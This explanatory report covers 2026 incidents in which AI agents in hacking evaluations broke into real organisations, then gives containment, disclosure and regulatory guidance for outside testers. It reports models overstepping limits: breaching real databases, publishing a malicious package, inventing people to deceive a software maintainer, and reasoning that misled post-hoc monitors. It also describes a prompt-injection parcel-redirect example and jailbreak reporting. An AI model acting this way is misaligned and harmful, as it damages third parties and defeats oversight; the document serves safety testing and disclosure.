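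This happened several times in 2026. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented cases come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research company Irregular.

### AISI's July tests

Starting on 25 July, AISI had seven models try to break into two simulated networks, one new and one older, to compare the networks. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

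Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about nine of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how the model usually behaves, because the runs were not independent. AISI traces most of the out-of-bounds actions to a sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and files online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

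AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the test itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

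Mistakes in the task instructions led some agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still exceeded the scope. OpenAI (2026) adds that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

### Irregular's tests

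Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline, and the models were told they had no internet access. But the test machines could reach the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of Irregular's fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an unreleased research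 model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed anything.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. NIST considers AI tools for reviewing transcripts still immature and expects testers to keep combining them with manual inspection.

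*Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular usually checks fictional names against real ones but missed this little-known domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read only the start of each transcript would probably have missed them.

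Irregular describes all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. A critic quoted by The Record objects that a shared root cause doesn't make them a single incident. The critic is right, since each organisation that a model broke into needs its own warning and repairs.

Other developers have reported breaches. OpenAI says one of its models exploited a real website during Irregular's tests and operated the site with credentials it had found. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The piece counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that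 four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party.

### How far the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had falsely believed that everything was simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that claim. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. The model stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

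Anthropic also built a simulated version of a hacking task that had no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline. This is the more useful finding for outside testers, because they can control the network but not how the developer trained the model.

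### Before the first run

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. Irregular promised a white paper on the subject without giving a date, and doesn't appear to have published it. The steps below combine the published advice with some inferences from the incidents.

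The tester should start with a written scope that lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and should repeat it in the model's instructions. Anthropic recommends giving orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than making claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An order still applies if a connection is open by mistake, but a model that has been told it is offline has some reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake.

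By default, the test should run in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox, that can connect only to the model. The model's access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants testers to verify this setup before every evaluation. Someone who didn't build the sandbox should check it, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that theirs was open. The checker can try every available route from the test machine to outside addresses and file the results. Anthropic also wants the model to look for a way out beforehand, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one.

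Testers should confirm that the task can be solved within its scope and give the agent a way to abort it. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Fictional names need checking again before each run because people keep registering new domains. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".invalid" that nobody can register, but a model that sees one may realise it is in a test. Buying the fictional company's domain costs little and avoids that problem.

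Some tests need the internet. Irregular argues that attack scenarios lose realism without it, since real attackers use it. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. If the agent needs only tools, the tester can install them in advance. If it needs more than that, the US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway. Even a permitted address can be risky if it accepts uploads, as the public software registry did in the Mythos 5 case. A read-only copy of the registry would let an agent download software but not publish it.

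Fernley's test needs less protection, but its agent can still send messages and move money. The research company should give the test copy an empty payment account and a mailbox that can't deliver to real people. Any passwords the agent uses should work only on the copy and expire when the test ends.

### While the agent is running

Anthropic asks testers to run a monitor that continuously checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

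Irregular found that existing security tools are poorly suited to keeping a test contained, because they flag most of the attacks the model is supposed to make. In an offline test, a simple network rule avoids much of this difficulty by ending the run if the agent tries to connect to anything other than the model, whatever its reason. When internet access is on, the monitor has to judge whether each action is part of the task, and it will make more mistakes.

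A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a run afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says its live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

The tester should decide in advance what ends a run. Reasonable triggers include contact with an unlisted address, a message to a real person, the use of credentials the tester didn't supply, and a failure of the monitor. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the stop should be automatic, or someone with the authority to order it should be on call overnight.

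### When something goes wrong

After stopping the run, the tester should cancel the agent's credentials and preserve the transcripts, the network logs and the test environment. The tester then has to warn the people affected, who may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, four days after its review began. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August.

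A contract can prevent some of this delay by naming the people to call, setting a deadline for each call, and specifying who contacts the victims. Irregular also wants testers and developers to agree beforehand how to share transcripts, which may contain a victim's passwords as well as a developer's secrets.

The US agencies encourage organisations to report near misses as well as incidents, and to check the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls before restarting any agent. However, their definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat these actions as instructed, not as the agent's own departure from its task. If Fernley's test agent wrote to a real customer, the customer would be just as confused whether hidden text had tricked the agent or it had acted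 on its own, so testers should follow the same steps in both cases.

### What university labs would need

The known cases involve a government institute, a specialist company and developers, so they don't show whether universities contain their tests better or worse. The lack of university cases is only slightly reassuring, because few university labs get unreleased models with the safeguards off, and a lab that kept no network logs might never learn of an incident. The rest of this discussion is mostly inference from how universities usually work.

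A shared university computing cluster may let every job reach the internet, because researchers need to download software and data. A lab that tests hacking agents should use separate machines, or a separate cloud account, with outgoing traffic blocked. It will also need help from security staff. When AISI's security staff alerted its evaluation team, the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. A campus security office watches thousands of machines and may not know about a test, so the lab should tell it which machines are involved and agree with it on who can disconnect them.

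University ethics boards mainly protect human participants. A test on a simulated network has no human participants, so a board might reasonably decide that the project is outside its remit. Yet AISI's agent tried to deceive real people who had never agreed to take part. A lab should tell the board this could happen, ask for a written answer, and arrange a separate technical review if the board declines to consider it.

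Nobody has settled who is liable when a test harms a third party. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that evaluators work under contract to developers, who generally set the test conditions. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers called for Congress to investigate Anthropic's culpability for the incidents in Irregular's environment. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said contracts need stronger terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

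A company could still sue the university if a lab's agent broke into its systems, even if the developer had granted the lab a safe harbor. Before signing, the lab should settle who is responsible for the network settings, who pays for a victim's repairs, and whether the university will defend students as well as staff. It should also ask the university's insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage that an AI agent does to outsiders, because the insurer might argue that deliberately running hacking software was not an accident.

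A lab that only types prompts and reads the answers can skip most of these precautions. They become necessary once a model can run code, send messages or spend money. A lab that can't provide them could ask the developer to host the test, or choose a task that works entirely offline.

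## Reporting flaws, publishing and getting them fixed

Suppose Fernley's research company finds, in the sixth week of testing, that a seller can hide a sentence in a product description that makes the agent send a customer's parcel to a different address. Fernley can repair its own agent. But if the weakness is in the underlying model, other companies' agents probably share it, and only the model's developer can fix it for all of them.

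### Writing the report

The tester should first repeat the attack in new sessions, preferably with a colleague following the written steps. A model's answers vary, so the result will be a rate, such as 14 successes in 20 sessions. The tester can also try the hidden sentence on a simple agent that uses the same model but none of Fernley's instructions, which helps to show whether the flaw lies with the model or with Fernley.

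The tester then has to identify in the report exactly what they attacked. "Claude" could mean any of several versions, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, that they need to know the model, the version, how the reporter accessed it and, because local laws differ, where the reporter is. On most of the forms, reporters enter only the model's name or put the rest in an open text box. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields because reporters want to finish quickly and recipients want enough detail to act.

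Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Nobody has to have suffered harm, and there need not be an attacker. A report should therefore name the policy as well as the behaviour. The research company's report might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
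| System | Fernley's agent, test build 14, with the full version name of the underlying model, reached from Germany through the developer's programming interface |
| Settings | The agent's instructions and tools, and the filters that were on |
| Steps | The hidden sentence and the customer's message, word for word, with transcripts |
| Success rate | 14 of 20 new sessions, with dates |
| Policy broken | The agent should change an address only when the customer asks |
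| Likely harm | Sellers could steal parcels; the test affected no real customers |
| Other systems | 9 of 20 sessions on a simple agent with the same model; 4 of 20 with another developer's model |
| Publication | The date on which the tester plans to publish, and what it will leave out |

A flaw's severity depends on how much harm an attacker could do, how easily, and to how many people. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that among jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, it worries most about those that work across many questions without making the answers worse, because it expects an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that it could be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

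Some evidence should not go in a report. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the reason, so a tester whose attack produces such an image should stop and get legal advice before sending anything. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems gave people reporting flaws any guidance on this.

### Finding someone to tell

Ordinary bug bounties pay for reports of software faults, such as a login page that can be bypassed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also pay for reports of some flaws in how their models behave. The table draws on Anthropic's report, OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its safety bounty, and a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, which compares all three companies.

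| Developer | What it rewards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden text that hijacks an agent or leaks a user's data; other agent actions that could plausibly cause material harm | A hijack must work at least half the time; jailbreaks count only in occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that get past its filters on biological questions, up to $45,000 each in February 2026 | Approved hackers only, under a non-disclosure agreement, using eight set questions |
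| Google | Hijacked agents that do harm or leak private data, and theft of a model's parameters, up to $20,000 | No rewards for hallucinations or for getting a model to produce forbidden content |

The parcel trick would pass OpenAI's 50% rule with 14 successes in 20 attempts. The rule keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. If 1,000 agents read a page with hidden text that works only 10% of the time, about 100 of them will follow it.

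A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or treats one group of people worse than another, has fewer options. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful answers by email and within its products but, unlike with the bounty, does not promise to pay for them.

According to the forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty had given only six rewards, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. The security bounty is much older, so little can be concluded from the gap alone. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but points out that OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects.

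Smaller companies are often harder to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, but jailbreaks in only 27% and hallucinations in 17%. A tester who finds a jailbreak may therefore have to find an individual employee who is willing to read the report.

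### Flaws that affect several companies

At the 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker covered, Carlini said it wasn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many deployers use. The developer can fix the model, but each deployer may need to switch off a tool or warn its customers in the meantime. The tester usually doesn't know who the deployers are, but the developer does, so the tester should ask the developer to warn them.

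Some attacks work on models from more than one developer. According to Longpre and colleagues, recipients don't share reports with other affected organisations by default, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each one. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed offer some coordination between organisations, and only three allow anonymous reports.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, needs only six answers and can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. It would save reporters a lot of typing, and its standard format should make it easier to see that two people have found the same flaw, though it can't make the recipients act on the reports.

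An outside tester cannot make developers publish together. Irregular notified four developers of the breaches during its tests in late July 2026. The developers disclosed them separately over seven weeks, and Google went last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). A shared date would have shown the public much sooner that the incidents had a common cause. Testers can propose one in their first message to every company, with a reason for each extension, so that the slowest company doesn't decide when everyone else finds out.

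### How long to wait and what to withhold

A waiting period before publication works best when developers have a specific flaw to fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to cause harm soon if malicious people exploit them, and technically fixable. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce treats most flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category.

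The distinction seems right. Publishing the fact that a chatbot flatters its users gives an attacker very little help, and there may be no patch to wait for, so keeping it secret would mainly protect the developer's reputation. But people could disagree about which category a flaw belongs in, and at the 2024 workshop Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a disclosure scheme that included a process for resolving disputes.

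Anthropic decides how quickly to deal with a jailbreak based partly on how widely known it is, how well it works, what a response would cost and how much that response would inconvenience honest users. Giving priority to widely known jailbreaks is reasonable, since more people will use them, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may wait longer for a response than one who posts it online. Setting a fixed publication date gives the company some reason to act sooner on a private report.

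Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, found jailbreaks for two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Geekweek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania* reports that Mindgard published a description of the attack in September without the technical details needed to reproduce it. Moonshot later told the BBC that it was analysing the findings and talking to the researchers. The usual 90-day disclosure period would have ended on 25 October, so Mindgard published early.

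Testers can make that choice separately for each part of a finding. The research company could quickly warn other retailers that text in product listings can redirect parcels. It could explain the technique once the developer has had time to respond, and keep the exact sentence private for as long as it still works somewhere. If a jailbreak produces a working recipe for a pathogen, testers should restrict the recipe permanently, because it stays dangerous even after every affected developer has fixed the jailbreak.

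Attacks are hard to replicate when their details are withheld, and waiting for a fix can make this harder, because the developer may have withdrawn the vulnerable version by the time the details are safer to publish. Readers can't repeat Mindgard's attack from its description, so they have to take the jailbreak on trust. They also can't judge the harm, because Mindgard didn't establish whether the models' answers about biological weapons would work in practice. Developers create the same difficulty when they withhold details. Anthropic removed several passages about its safeguards from its risk report for public safety, so readers can't assess those safeguards.

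A tester that withholds the text of an attack can still make its findings partly checkable. It can give everything to a second group under a confidentiality agreement and publish that group's result. It can release a harmless version of the attack, with the scoring rules and all the counts. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld text, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. When the text comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the tester hasn't changed the text.

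### Publication and the life of a model

Even a quick review may not cover a developer's newest model by the time it is published. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR started its official review of the section on automated research on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April and published on 8 May, 63 days after it began. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that its conclusions don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

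METR was quick by academic standards. It had a small team, shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff and didn't have to wait for a journal. An academic who started on the same day and took eight months would have published in early November. By then, according to its list of posts, METR had published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Findings about a method stay relevant longer than findings about a product. METR's criticism of how Anthropic surveyed its own staff applies to any later survey with the same design, while a report that one sentence jailbreaks Opus 4.6 may be out of date within weeks. A lab that finds such a jailbreak should publish a short, dated note as soon as disclosure allows, then rerun the attack on the current version of the model before the full paper appears.

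### What outside findings have changed

The fastest well-documented repair followed work by CAISI, the American government institute. In July 2025 it found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

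The same post describes slower work with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 the Institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the Institute attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the filters further. For example, the Institute found ways to get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts.

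These were real improvements, although the description of them comes from OpenAI. The Institute also had help that few outsiders get. It could use helpful-only models, read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and run attacks without losing its accounts, and it met OpenAI's staff about once a week.

Reviews of a developer's methods have had more mixed results. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations on its gpt-oss experiments. METR's table lists eight as adopted, probably because METR considers one of the nine only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

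One change concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on the other three biology tests. The old version had overestimated the models' performance, so after METR asked for more checks, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data for its experiments.

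OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation on criteria for a dangerous level of ability. It first told METR that it used a holistic process, and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. The review improved the measurements, but readers still couldn't tell what result would have counted as dangerous.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report led to smaller changes. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

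Five employees initially chose other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, a possibility the report's argument didn't cover.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. A reviewer can therefore agree with a conclusion while finding the published argument for it inadequate.

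METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, one acknowledging the missing answer and one adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. In METR's assessment, these would settle one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor. Its review doesn't prove that Anthropic made the corrections. In a similar exchange over Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March and expected the public text to follow it. Both cases suggest that an outside review can make a developer's claims more accurate, but they aren't evidence that it made the model safer.

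### How often developers fix what outsiders report

No published study appears to measure how often AI developers fix the flaws that outsiders report to them. Piao and colleagues studied policies rather than repairs, but they cite earlier research in which a team told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

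The known cases don't show how often developers fix reported flaws, because the public hears of so few. Developers describe the reports they acted on, and testers tend to go to the press with reports they think a developer has neglected. These accounts seldom cover reports that a developer rejected for good reason or flaws that it fixed quietly. Mindgard, for example, went to the press about a ChatGPT prompt that produced gruesome and sexualised images. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, Mindgard reported the prompt in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but small changes got around the block. OpenAI added more protection after the BBC made enquiries, but further variations still produced disturbing images.

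Comparing fix rates for published and privately reported flaws can easily mislead, as a recent case outside frontier models shows. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. All five flaws they published have fixes, but many of those they reported privately do not. Publicity may have hurried the companies along, or the researchers may have published only flaws that were already fixed or close to it.

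To calculate a fix rate, researchers would need a register of every report, including rejected ones, with the date the developer received it, the developer's decision and the date of any repair. They would also have to agree on what counts as fixed. A developer can easily block one sentence, but Mindgard's experience suggests this may achieve little. With an open-weight model, the developer can correct the next release but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

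When the developer announces a fix for the parcel trick, Fernley can at least check it. The research company should retry the original sentence, then try 20 rewordings and a German version, and record the success rate for each.

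## What laws and standards ask of an outside tester

Suppose the bank that handles Fernley's payments won't connect the agent until Fernley provides an "independent assessment". The bank might want a test of the agent, an audit of how Fernley runs it, or a certificate for Fernley's management system (its policies, roles and regular reviews). The research company can supply only the test.

None of these can replace another. A certified company may keep a risk register and hold a yearly review meeting and still launch an agent that gives products away for free.

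The table shows what the main laws and public commitments required in December 2026. None of them required a management-system certificate. Requests for one usually come from customers, as part of a contract.

| Rule | What it demands | From whom | Force | Could a university lab do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests of the model, by insiders or outsiders | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models | Law, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, but developers needn't ask one |
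| EU Code of Practice, outside evaluations | Tests by independent outsiders | Companies that signed the Code | Voluntary way to comply with the law | Yes, if its security is good enough |
| EU Code of Practice, risk assurance | Checks on risk management, by outsiders where appropriate | Companies that signed the Code | Voluntary way to comply with the law | Rarely alone |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit | Large frontier developers | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Rarely alone |
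| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports, but no outside audit | Frontier developers | Law; the RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 | No outside work required |
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The six companies that signed | Promise without legal force | Possibly, as an evaluator |

Fernley didn't train the model, so these rules don't oblige it to commission a red team. It does have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The bank's demand is a matter of contract, and Fernley can ask the bank which kind of assessment it wants.

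### When the EU expects outside testing

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the Code of Practice assumed that the rules would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

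These companies must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't oblige them to use outside testers. The expectation of outside testing comes from the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way.

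Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions.

A signatory can skip outside tests for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must create no materially different way for harm to occur, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. If a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested scores lower on biology but higher on hacking, the developer might skip the outside biology tests but not the hacking tests. This exception depends partly on quick benchmarks that the developer runs itself, and a weak harness could make a dangerous model look eligible.

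The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Experienced testers are scarce, so some searches may fail despite a real effort, but a developer could also offer terms that no careful tester would accept. The developer would have to justify the lack of outside testing in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so testers who turn down unreasonable terms should record their reasons.

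### Qualifications, access and time

Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, suitable information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The Code accepts a PhD, recognised publications, development of a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as signs of a team member's expertise. Many university labs could easily meet the expertise requirement. They are more likely to fall short on security, especially if students keep research data on their own laptops.

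The Code defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. A single researcher can therefore qualify. A small fee doesn't obviously create dependence, but a grant that pays for half a testing lab's staff might. The definition doesn't mention control over publication, so a testing lab could arguably count as independent even under a contract like OpenAI's supplier terms, which require approval before the lab publishes anything.

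Evaluators must also have adequate access, which may include, "as appropriate", gradients, activations, the model's reasoning and a helpful-only version. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so if every developer gave testers only a chat window, each could argue that it was following best practice.

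In the Code's introduction, signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, which gives testers some help. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to the access levels they define, from black-box access as best practice to white-box access as more innovative. Their reading is useful for negotiating a contract, but it doesn't bind the Commission.

The Code also gives a norm of at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. A lab that received a model on Monday 1 February 2027 would have until Friday 26 February to adapt its tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The figure is an example, so a shorter period isn't automatically a breach, but a developer that allows only a week should be able to explain why that was enough.

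Signatories may not store or analyse an outside tester's inputs and outputs during these tests without permission. This protects a lab's private test questions.

### Access after release

For university labs, the Code's rules on monitoring released models may be more useful than its rules on testing before release. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish criteria for choosing among evaluators who apply. This duty doesn't apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question.

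A signatory may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must avoid deliberately disrupting the service, misusing private data or endangering the public, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of a finding, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase systemic risk.

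Researchers asked for much the same protection in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Six weeks is also much shorter than the usual 90 days. But the protection covers only evaluators that a signatory has accepted, so a student who tests the same model through an ordinary account can't rely on it. The exception for dangerous disclosures could also cover many of the jailbreaks that developers would most like to keep quiet.

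### Audits and official tests in the EU

The Code also provides for audits. A signatory must give its board, or another independent body, assurance that its risk management is adequate, and must use outsiders for this "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets these duties and adds a checklist for dividing responsibility within a company. A red team's findings would be only part of the evidence for such an audit.

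*Article 92* also allows the European Commission's AI Office to test a model itself when it lacks the information to judge whether a company complies, or in order to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

A developer might have to give these experts much deeper access than it would give testers it invites. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the computers that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also have the developer switch off logging of the Commission's work.

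When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with the developer in question or any other over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, staff and resources. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR and Apollo would have much more to declare than a professor who has tested models only through public accounts. The professor could respond to a public call for experts, or the Commission could appoint them directly if they sat on the EU's scientific panel.

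The AI Office's first formal requests for information included questions about independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That article dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions are a preliminary step and do not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the rules.

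### Illinois, New York, California and the White House

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

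Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds close to testing a model. But the statute, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), calls for "an independent audit of compliance". On that reading, an auditor would check that the developer carried out the tests it promised in its safety framework, and might bring in a red team only if the records left doubt about a safeguard.

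Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A university lab would struggle to conduct such an audit alone because few researchers have formal auditing experience. Shares in the developer held by the university's endowment could also disqualify the lab, depending on how the state treats indirect holdings. The lab could more realistically test a safeguard as a subcontractor to an assurance firm.

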